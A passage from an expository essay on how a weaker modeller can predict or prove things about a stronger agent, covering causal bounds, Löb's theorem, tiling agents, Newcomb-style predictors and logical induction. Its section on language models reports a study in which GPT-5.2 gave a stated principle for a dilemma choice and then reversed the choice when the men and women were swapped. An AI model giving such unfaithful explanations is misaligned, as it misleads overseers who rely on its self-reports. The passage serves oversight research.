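Her model need not be true. Bellot and colleagues assume only that she is a grounded agent, whose beliefs about the effects of her decisions are correct in the environment where Bob has observed her. In symbols, for every decision d,

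P̂_d(V) = P_d(V),

where V stands for all the variables, P_d gives the actual probabilities when she makes decision d, and P̂_d gives the probabilities in her model. This could be a reasonable assumption if she learned by trial and error in that environment.

Alice is weakly predictable in a new situation if Bob can rule out at least one decision. To rule out a decision, he has to show that it would not be the best one under any of the models she could have, given what he has observed. She is strongly predictable if he can rule out every decision except one.

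### Two models that fit the same observations

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, the agent is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, labelled 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient gets well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, Z, is also either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type.

Bob has seen how often patients with each blood pressure get well under each treatment. Now Alice will treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. The table shows two models she might have. Each cell gives the result of treatment 0 followed by the result of treatment 1.

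| Type of patient | Usual blood pressure | Usual results | Model A, pressure fixed at 1 | Model B, pressure fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill, well | ill, well | ill, well |
| 2 | 0 | ill, well | ill, ill | well, ill |
| 3 | 0 | well, ill | ill, well | well, ill |
| 4 | 1 | well, well | well, well | well, well |
| 5 | 0 | ill, ill | ill, well | well, ill |
| Share who get well | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

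The usual results are the same under both models, so Alice would normally choose treatment 1 whichever model she had. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, her best choice depends on the model. Under model A, treatment 1 has an expected utility of 0.8 and treatment 0 has 0.2. Under model B, treatment 1 has 0.4 and treatment 0 has 0.8.

Bob could watch a million more ordinary patients without finding out which model Alice has. The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is normally 0, and he never sees what happens to them when it is 1. Whether Alice's theory about those patients is excellent or poor has made no difference to anything Bob has seen.

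### What Bob can rule out

Bob can still narrow down what Alice might believe. Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to Alice's model. For the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure is already 1, the second drug changes nothing, so a grounded Alice must have correct beliefs about how often each treatment works for them. She could believe anything about the other 60 per cent.

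Treatment 1 works for all of that 40 per cent. Its expected utility is therefore at least 0.4, if she thinks it would fail for everyone else, and at most 1, if she thinks it would always work. Treatment 0 works for only half of the 40 per cent, so its expected utility is between 0.2 and 0.8. The smallest possible preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is

0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4,

and the smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is

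0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

Neither is above zero, so Bob can't rule out either treatment. His observations have narrowed the possible range of the gap in favour of treatment 1 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. But he can't raise the lower limit, because model B fits everything he has seen and has a gap of exactly −0.4.

Theorem 1 extends this reasoning to any number of decisions. It also allows Alice to see some information, c, before she chooses, such as the patient's age. For each decision d, let p_d be the share of ordinary cases that have both c and z, and let m_d be the average value of Y in those cases. Let q_d be the share of cases in which Z normally has some value other than z, which is 1 − P_d(z). Bob can rule out a decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

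m_d × p_d / (p_d + q_d) > (m_d* × p_d* + q_d*) / (p_d* + q_d*).

The left-hand side is the lowest expected utility that d could have in Alice's model, and the right-hand side is the highest that d* could have. Bob counts the cases in which Z normally has some other value as failures for d and successes for d*. The denominators account for the fact that fixing Z may change which patients have the characteristics c. If Alice sees no such information, both denominators equal 1 and we get the calculation above.

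The theorem implies that Bob needs a great deal of experience of the new condition. Suppose that Alice's choice of treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, and that among patients with a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 works for a share s and treatment 0 for a share t. Bob can rule out treatment 0 only if

P(z) × (s − t) > 1 − P(z).

In the example, s is 1 and t is 0.5, so more than two-thirds of Bob's ordinary patients would need to have a blood pressure of 1. Even if treatment 1 always worked for these patients and treatment 0 never did, more than half of his ordinary patients would need to have that blood pressure. If the second drug created a condition that Bob had seen in only a minority of patients, he could not rule out either treatment.

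The formula does not depend on which treatment Alice chose in the past. If she is grounded and wants patients to get well, Bob can work out her past choices from how well each treatment worked. He needs a record of the results of both treatments. If Alice always chose the better one, Bob would never see what the other does, so Bellot and colleagues assume that she sometimes tries each of them. A clinical trial run by someone else would also give him this record. Bob doesn't need the record for the bounds that hold whatever Alice knows. He can calculate those from his own credences, as long as he shares her view of what each action would achieve in each state of the world.

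The limits also don't give probabilities. A gap between −0.4 and 0.8 doesn't mean that Alice has a two-thirds chance of preferring treatment 1. To forecast her choice, Bob would have to decide how likely each model is, and if he misjudged the relative probability of models A and B, he couldn't correct the mistake by observing ordinary patients.

### Unspecified changes and additional environments

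So far, Bob and Alice have both known exactly what the second drug does. Suppose instead that Alice moves to another hospital and learns that something different determines patients' blood pressure there, but neither she nor Bob learns what it is. Theorem 3 shows that Bob then can't rule out any decision Alice might make, however much he has observed.

Suppose Alice thinks that every patient's blood pressure will be the reverse of what it was. Bob has never seen any of these patients in the condition she now expects, so she could believe that treatment 0 will work for everyone and treatment 1 for nobody, or the opposite, without contradicting any of his observations. The preference gap can therefore be anything from −1 to 1.

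It helps a little if Bob and Alice both know how common each blood pressure is in the new hospital. In one version of the example, 90 per cent of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40 per cent of the old ones. For patients with a blood pressure of 1, the smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is then roughly −0.55, but the smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is still −1. Bellot and colleagues note that this method doesn't always give the narrowest possible limits, so Alice may be more predictable than these limits imply.

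Bob can gain much more by observing Alice in several environments, if she is grounded in all of them. Suppose a new clinic will fix both blood pressure and diet at 1, and only 30 per cent of ordinary patients naturally have both at 1. Among these patients, treatment 1 works for 90 per cent and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. The expected utility of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and that of treatment 0 could be as high as 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.82, so Bob can't rule out treatment 0.

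Now suppose Bob has also observed a hospital that fixes blood pressure at 1 but leaves diet alone, where 80 per cent of patients have a diet of 1 and the treatments are as effective for them as before. The lowest possible expected utility for treatment 1 is now 0.72, and the highest possible for treatment 0 is 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.52. Bob can therefore be sure that Alice will choose treatment 1 in the new clinic, although he has never seen her work under those conditions.

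Theorem 2 covers the general case. Bob calculates limits from every environment and keeps the best ones, so the lower limit for one treatment and the upper limit for the other can come from different hospitals. Additional environments never make the limits worse. But the improvement comes from observing conditions closer to the new ones, so adding more ordinary patients would not have had the same effect.

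### Mistaken beliefs and proxy goals

Alice's beliefs about ordinary patients may be only roughly correct. Bellot and colleagues let her probabilities differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, which means she misjudges the probability of any event by at most 0.1. They generated random sets of beliefs within this distance and found smallest gaps of −0.55 in favour of treatment 1 and −0.88 in favour of treatment 0. Random sampling tends to miss the most extreme cases, and an exact calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9.

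If Alice sometimes chooses a decision that is slightly worse than the best one, Bob can rule out a decision only when it is worse than the best one by more than the smallest difference she reliably notices.

Alice's goal may also differ slightly from what Bob measures. Suppose Bob uses a blood test to decide whether a patient is well, while Alice has her own idea of health. Suppose also that when the test finds that a patient is well, she agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. The smallest gaps are then −0.64 and −0.82. Even if she always agreed in those cases, the limit for treatment 1 would be −0.6 instead of −0.4, because she might also consider patients well when the test finds that they are ill.

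If Bob knows nothing about how her idea of health relates to his test, both limits fall to −1 and his observations don't help him. He then needs some other reason to think he knows roughly what she wants, as he did in the maze.

Knowing something about the structure of Alice's model can help far more than additional data. In the medical example, a patient's type affects both their blood pressure and their response to treatment. Suppose Bob learns that Alice believes there is no such common cause. She must then expect patients whose blood pressure is fixed at 1 to respond like those who have that blood pressure naturally. Treatment 1 works for all of those patients and treatment 0 for half of them, so the preference gap is exactly 0.5 and Bob can be certain that she will choose treatment 1, even if her belief is false. Bellot and colleagues find that a weaker assumption, that the common cause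 disappears once we account for another observed variable, also narrows the limits.

Some of Alice's beliefs remain hidden however she behaves. For example, she might believe that a patient of one sex would have done better or worse as a member of the other, with everything else about the case the same. Bellot and colleagues show that the range of differences consistent with her behaviour always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Bob therefore can't conclude from her behaviour alone that she thinks a decision is unfair in this sense, or that she thinks it is close to fair.

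All these results assume unlimited data and no feedback between variables. If diet and blood pressure affected each other, the limits might be wrong.

### Language models that predict other language models

Bellot and colleagues don't use an agent's stated reasons, because the agent may not act on them. Language models are convenient for testing whether stated reasons help predict what an agent will do, since researchers can change a question slightly and see whether the model's answer changes.

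Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict the answers of 18 others. Most of the predictors were small or medium-sized, while the models they predicted included stronger ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each predictor saw a question, the other model's answer to it and a second, similar question, then predicted the other model's answer to the second. It did this once without and once with the other model's explanation of its first answer. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from real data on subjects such as heart disease and income, and the questions in each pair differed in at most two details.

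Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations provided:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rose from 75 to 81 per cent, for example, this would be 0.06/0.25, or 24 per cent. The actual figures ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on which model gave the explanations. So a weaker modeller can use a stronger agent's account of itself, at least for yes-or-no questions that both understand. The experiment did not test whether an explanation helps when it relies on concepts the modeller lacks.

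Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A predictor that accepted the stated principle would have been wrong about the goal, as Bob may be about the cheese.

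A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues think this is partly because a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. Researchers disagree about how to interpret results like this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, after both were trained to predict it. It also describes the objection that models are simply better at predicting whatever resembles them, and that each model resembles itself most. If the objection is right, Bob's forecasts should get worse as Alice's thinking becomes less like his.

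Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, tested how much a modeller can learn from past behaviour alone. They trained forecasters on many examples of what each of two small models had done. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. A forecaster read one piece of reasoning and predicted how often the model would give the same answer again, or which parts of the question the answer depended on. The trained forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have much greater general ability but read the same reasoning without this training.

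Each of these forecasters began as a copy of the model it was predicting, and they did better than forecasters that started from random settings. Bob has no copy of Alice's mind to start from. The forecasters needed some further training before they could handle a new type of problem, which fits Bellot and colleagues' conclusion that Bob needs observations from conditions close to the new ones.

Looking inside the agent may not help a modeller predict it much better, even when the modeller is the stronger of the two. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour of two much weaker models. In one case, Gemma, one of the weaker models, misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigators renamed the function's inputs from "max"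 and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. To predict this, Opus had to know that the names were causing the error, not just understand the function.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus three tools for reading the weaker models' internal activity, and none of them improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the feature the investigators had changed and the behaviour in question. But one tool's output explicitly named the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect.

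## Proving facts about an agent you cannot simulate

Looking inside an agent can help Bob much more when its workings are simple enough to reason about. Suppose Alice is a computer program that searches for two factors of a 600-digit number. Bob has her code, but running the search would take him centuries. The last few lines of the code multiply the two numbers she has found and print them only if the product is the number she was given. Bob can prove from those lines that any answer she prints will be correct, although he has no idea what it will be. The same lines don't guarantee that she will ever print one.

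*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) asks how an AI system could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. Arbital defines Vingean reflection more broadly, as reasoning about a thinking system whose exact outputs you can't predict, especially one similar to yourself. By that definition, a person deciding whether to think for another minute is also engaged in Vingean reflection, because they don't yet know what they will conclude.

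Vingean uncertainty left Bob sure of a result but not of the actions leading to it, and here he tries to prove the result. If G is the goal, he looks for a proof that

for every action a, if Alice does a, then G.

The statement covers whatever she does without specifying what that is. Deep Blue's programmers could reason in a similar way, though informally. They couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe it would choose moves that helped it win.

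### When Alice acts on proofs

Multiplication is an easy check to understand, but most goals have nothing like it. Researchers therefore often imagine an Alice who acts only when she has found a proof, in some formal theory T, that her action will achieve G. Bob doesn't know which proofs she will find, so to be sure that her actions will work he needs to know that

for every action a, if T proves "a leads to G", then a leads to G.

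Bob can accept proofs by Alice that he will never see if his own theory is strong enough to prove that hers is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. For example, he can do this if he uses ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, and she uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Alice may still be a much better mathematician than Bob, because a fast enough computer would let her find proofs in PA that he could never reach.

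The difficulty starts when Alice and Bob use the same theory, T. Bob can check any proof Alice shows him. But to trust her proofs before seeing them, he has to prove in T that whatever T proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, applies to any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

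So Bob can't show that a proof of P would imply that P is true unless he can already prove P, in which case he doesn't need to trust anyone about it.

If Bob accepted □P → P for every sentence P anyway, he would have to accept it for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1, and a theory that proves a contradiction proves everything. Bob could therefore prove that each of Alice's plans will work and also that it will fail.

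The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to their own provability in this way. Assume that T proves □P → P. T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. A computer could check that proof mechanically, so "L has a proof" also has a proof.
2. L is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". Combining this with step 1 gives a proof of P.
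3. By the assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
5. T can therefore also prove that L has a proof, and from this and step 3 it follows that P.

Bob has the same problem if Alice's theory is stronger than his. Suppose it contains all his axioms and some others. Her theory then proves everything T proves, so if Bob could show that all her theorems were true, he would have shown that all of T's were. Demski and Garrabrant say this obstacle makes it impossible to consistently trust reasoning systems more powerful than yourself. That is right if "more powerful" means having stronger axioms, but it doesn't apply if Alice has weaker axioms than Bob and a faster computer.

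### Why trust runs out

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) wanted to describe agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents, which would approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to formalize this leads to what they call the Löbian obstacle.

Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every sentence P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P." Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and T₃ from T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can show that a successor using T₂ will prove only truths, so it can safely hand over to that successor. The successor can hand over to one that uses T₁, which can hand over to one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve even an exact copy of itself by this method.

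Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow 100 handovers, but the agents' axioms would still get weaker each time. Someone would also have to guess at the start how many handovers the agents would need.

Another option is to approve any successor that acts only on proofs in T, without first showing that T's theorems are true. The chain can then go on forever, but no agent in it can adopt a better theory. Bob knows that each agent will follow the rule, but he hasn't proved that its actions will achieve G.

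A method that lets every agent fully trust the next can fail in a different way. Suppose the goal is for someone to eventually press a button, and each day's agent can either press it or leave it to tomorrow's agent. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed. If today's agent trusts that proof, it can conclude that the button will get pressed, and do nothing. Every later agent can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses it, a problem called the procrastination paradox. A commenter on *Tiling Agents*, a forum post proposing a way round the obstacle, raised it to show that an agent may prove that its goal will be achieved when it won't be. The chain that starts with T₁₀₀ avoids the paradox, because the agent that uses T₀ can't justify waiting for a successor and has to press the button itself.

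Bob could also give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. But small doubts add up. If each handover independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of going well, the chance that 1,000 handovers all go well is only 37 per cent.

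### Using Löb's theorem to make predictions

Löb's theorem can also help Bob. Suppose two programs play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each has the other's code, looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. They can't predict each other by simulation, because the first would have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on forever.

Bob can still predict the two programs. Let P be "both cooperate". If P has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so it will cooperate too. Bob has therefore shown that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof, so both programs cooperate. This argument assumes the programs can search for as long as they need, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a form of Löb's theorem that applies to reasoners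 with limited memory and speed.

The own-model strategy can fail badly for agents that decide by proof. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof that one choice leads to more money than the other, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that $5 is better. Bob would naturally predict that it takes the $10.

Now let P be "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true, and by Löb's theorem P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5. Bob gets this right only if he reads the agent's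 program, since its goal would suggest that it takes the $10.

### Agent simulates predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, Alice faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor called Omega has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box. Otherwise, it has left the closed box empty.

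In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". Alice has far more computing power than Omega, which is in Bob's position. Omega can't run her program, so it looks for a short proof of what she will do. But she can run Omega's program, so she knows what is in the closed box before she chooses. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whether the closed box is full or empty, so she takes both. Omega can follow this argument without running her program, because she makes the same choice in either case. It leaves the closed box empty, and Alice gets $1,000. If she had been unable to simulate Omega, she might have got $1 million.

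So a weak predictor can sometimes forecast a strong agent perfectly. Alice did an enormous calculation to find out what was in the box, but her choice didn't depend on the answer.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a forum post, works out two cases in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. In both, the agent, Alice, looks for a proof that one of her actions will get her $1,001,000, then $1 million, then $1,000, then nothing. She takes the first action for which she finds such a proof. The predictor, Omega, fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that she will take only that box.

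In the first case, Alice searches proofs in ZFC up to some length N, while Omega searches all the proofs in PA. She can't run Omega's search, but she can reason about it. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that she will take only the closed box, she will. Her own search is finite, so if she does take only the closed box, the steps of her program's run give a proof of this in PA. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the closed box is full exactly when she takes it alone. She finds a proof that doing so gets her $1 million and no proof of anything better, so she takes only that box. Omega finds the PA proof that she will, so it fills the box.

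In the second case, Omega searches proofs in ZFC up to length N, and Alice searches all proofs in PA. Omega's search is now the finite one, so PA can prove what is in the closed box by writing out every step of Omega's program. If the box were full, Alice would prove that taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000, which is the first thing she looks for. If the box is empty, she will prove that taking both gets her $1,000 and find no proof of anything better. Either way she takes both, and ZFC has a short proof of this, so Omega finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

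| | Alice searches | Omega searches | Alice takes | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | ZFC, up to length N | All of PA | The closed box | $1,000,000 |
| Second case | All of PA | ZFC, up to length N | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Omega's forecast is right both times. A real computer cannot search all the proofs in PA, so in these cases the stronger searcher has an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever succeed. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* notes that there is also a finite version.

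One commenter on the two cases pointed out that in the second, Alice's axioms don't imply that Omega's are consistent, so taking both boxes might be reasonable. The commenter was still worried that she can prove in her theory that taking only the closed box would get her nothing, but not that it would get her $1 million. As in the choice between $5 and $10, the proof is correct, but it is about an action she doesn't take.

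Alice might do better by thinking less. If her program stopped after a short search, before she could work out what was in the box, there could be a short proof that she takes the closed box alone, and Omega could find it. Deciding this after she has simulated Omega wouldn't be enough, because Omega's forecast depends on what her program would do from the start.

Omega's method fails when no short proof exists. Suppose Alice takes the closed box alone only if the 10^100th digit of π is even. Nobody knows a practical way to find that digit, so Omega will probably run out of time. It then leaves the box empty by default, whatever she is going to do. A modeller in this position needs to assign a probability to each of Alice's possible choices.

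### Learning patterns in what a program does

Standard probability theory can't represent Bob's uncertainty about the digits of π, since it requires him to be certain of every digit already. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and his colleagues describe a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a credence of 0.3 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. Each day a slow process adds to a list of proved theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day. It would risk 50 cents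 a day until the proof appeared, then make 50 cents a day at no risk.

The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit them. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and his colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of this work, explains why the prices come to reflect patterns. If an efficient method could find a pattern that the prices kept failing to reflect, a trader could use that method to exploit the market.

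Suppose Alice's program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The only way to be sure about her output in the nth situation is to run the program, which takes 2^n days. For the 30th situation, that is about 3 million years. But it takes almost no time to write down the claim "in situation n, she outputs 0, 1 or 2", and each of these claims has a proof, though it may be very long. If the price of the nth claim on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents. The price on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, so Bob will eventually be nearly certain of the nth claim by day n, long before he could finish running the program.

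*Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. In the analogy, Ramanujan keeps producing true claims without proofs, and Hardy slowly checks them. After verifying enough of them, Hardy starts to believe new ones immediately, even though their proofs are getting further out of his reach.

If Bob can't find a pattern, he can still learn how often something happens. Suppose Alice's program opens door 1 in 60 per cent of situations, and no efficient method can predict which ones. A logical inductor's credence that she will open it in the nth situation approaches 0.6 as n grows. Similarly, its credence that a distant digit of π is a 7 approaches 0.1, assuming those digits are hard to predict.

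Even when these credences are right, they can look badly calibrated. Suppose there are groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 claims, and the claims in each group are either all true or all false, depending on a digit Bob cannot predict. Bob should give each claim a credence of 0.5. If the fourth group is true, at least 90 per cent of the claims so far will have been true. If the fifth is then false, that figure will fall to 10 per cent at most. Bob will look badly calibrated both times, although he could not have done better.

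Logical induction also partly avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. A logical inductor can't prove that its own theory is consistent, but for any given length, it learns to give a high probability to the claim that no proof up to that length reaches a contradiction. It can learn the same about a stronger theory, such as Alice's, if that theory is consistent. This is weaker than believing everything she proves, because a consistent theory can prove false things. The inductor also learns to trust its own later credences, which come from more computation, much as Bob defers to an expert's.

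Alice may be able to simulate Bob and do the opposite of what he predicts. *Logical Induction* considers a sentence that defeats predictions in a similar way, because it is true exactly when its market price is below 50 cents. Traders would profit by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at any other price. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. The paper therefore allows them to change their orders only gradually as the price changes, and the price settles close to 50 cents.

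### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

A logical inductor's credences become fully consistent with one another only in the limit of infinitely many days. Before then, Bob may give a claim a higher credence than something that follows from it.

The results about patterns also hold only in the limit. For any margin of error, there is some day N after which Bob's credence about the nth situation on day n stays within that margin, but N can be arbitrarily large, and Bob can't tell whether he has reached it. If someone replaced the prices for the first million days with nonsense, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could make only a limited profit from those days. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about a single forecast, such as what Alice will do tomorrow.

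Garrabrant and his colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and has no way to select the questions worth working on.

### A readable description of the agent

To prove anything about Alice, Bob needs a description of how she makes decisions. He also needs one to use a logical inductor, which requires precise claims about her program and eventual feedback on whether they were true. Strategies based on her goals, her knowledge or her past behaviour do not need such a description.

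Bob also has to be able to understand the description. He could prove that the factoring program's answers would be correct because a few lines of its code did all the checking. A list of the billions of numbers inside a neural network describes it completely, but Bob might not find a short argument about what the network will do. His proof also may not apply to the real Alice if the description leaves something out. For example, a computer running the factoring program could develop a fault and print the wrong number.

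Bob must be able to state the agent's goal as precisely as her program. That is easy for "the two factors multiply to give this number", but much harder for "the patient recovers". Even if the patient could define recovery exactly, he couldn't start a proof, because he has no description of how his surgeon makes decisions.
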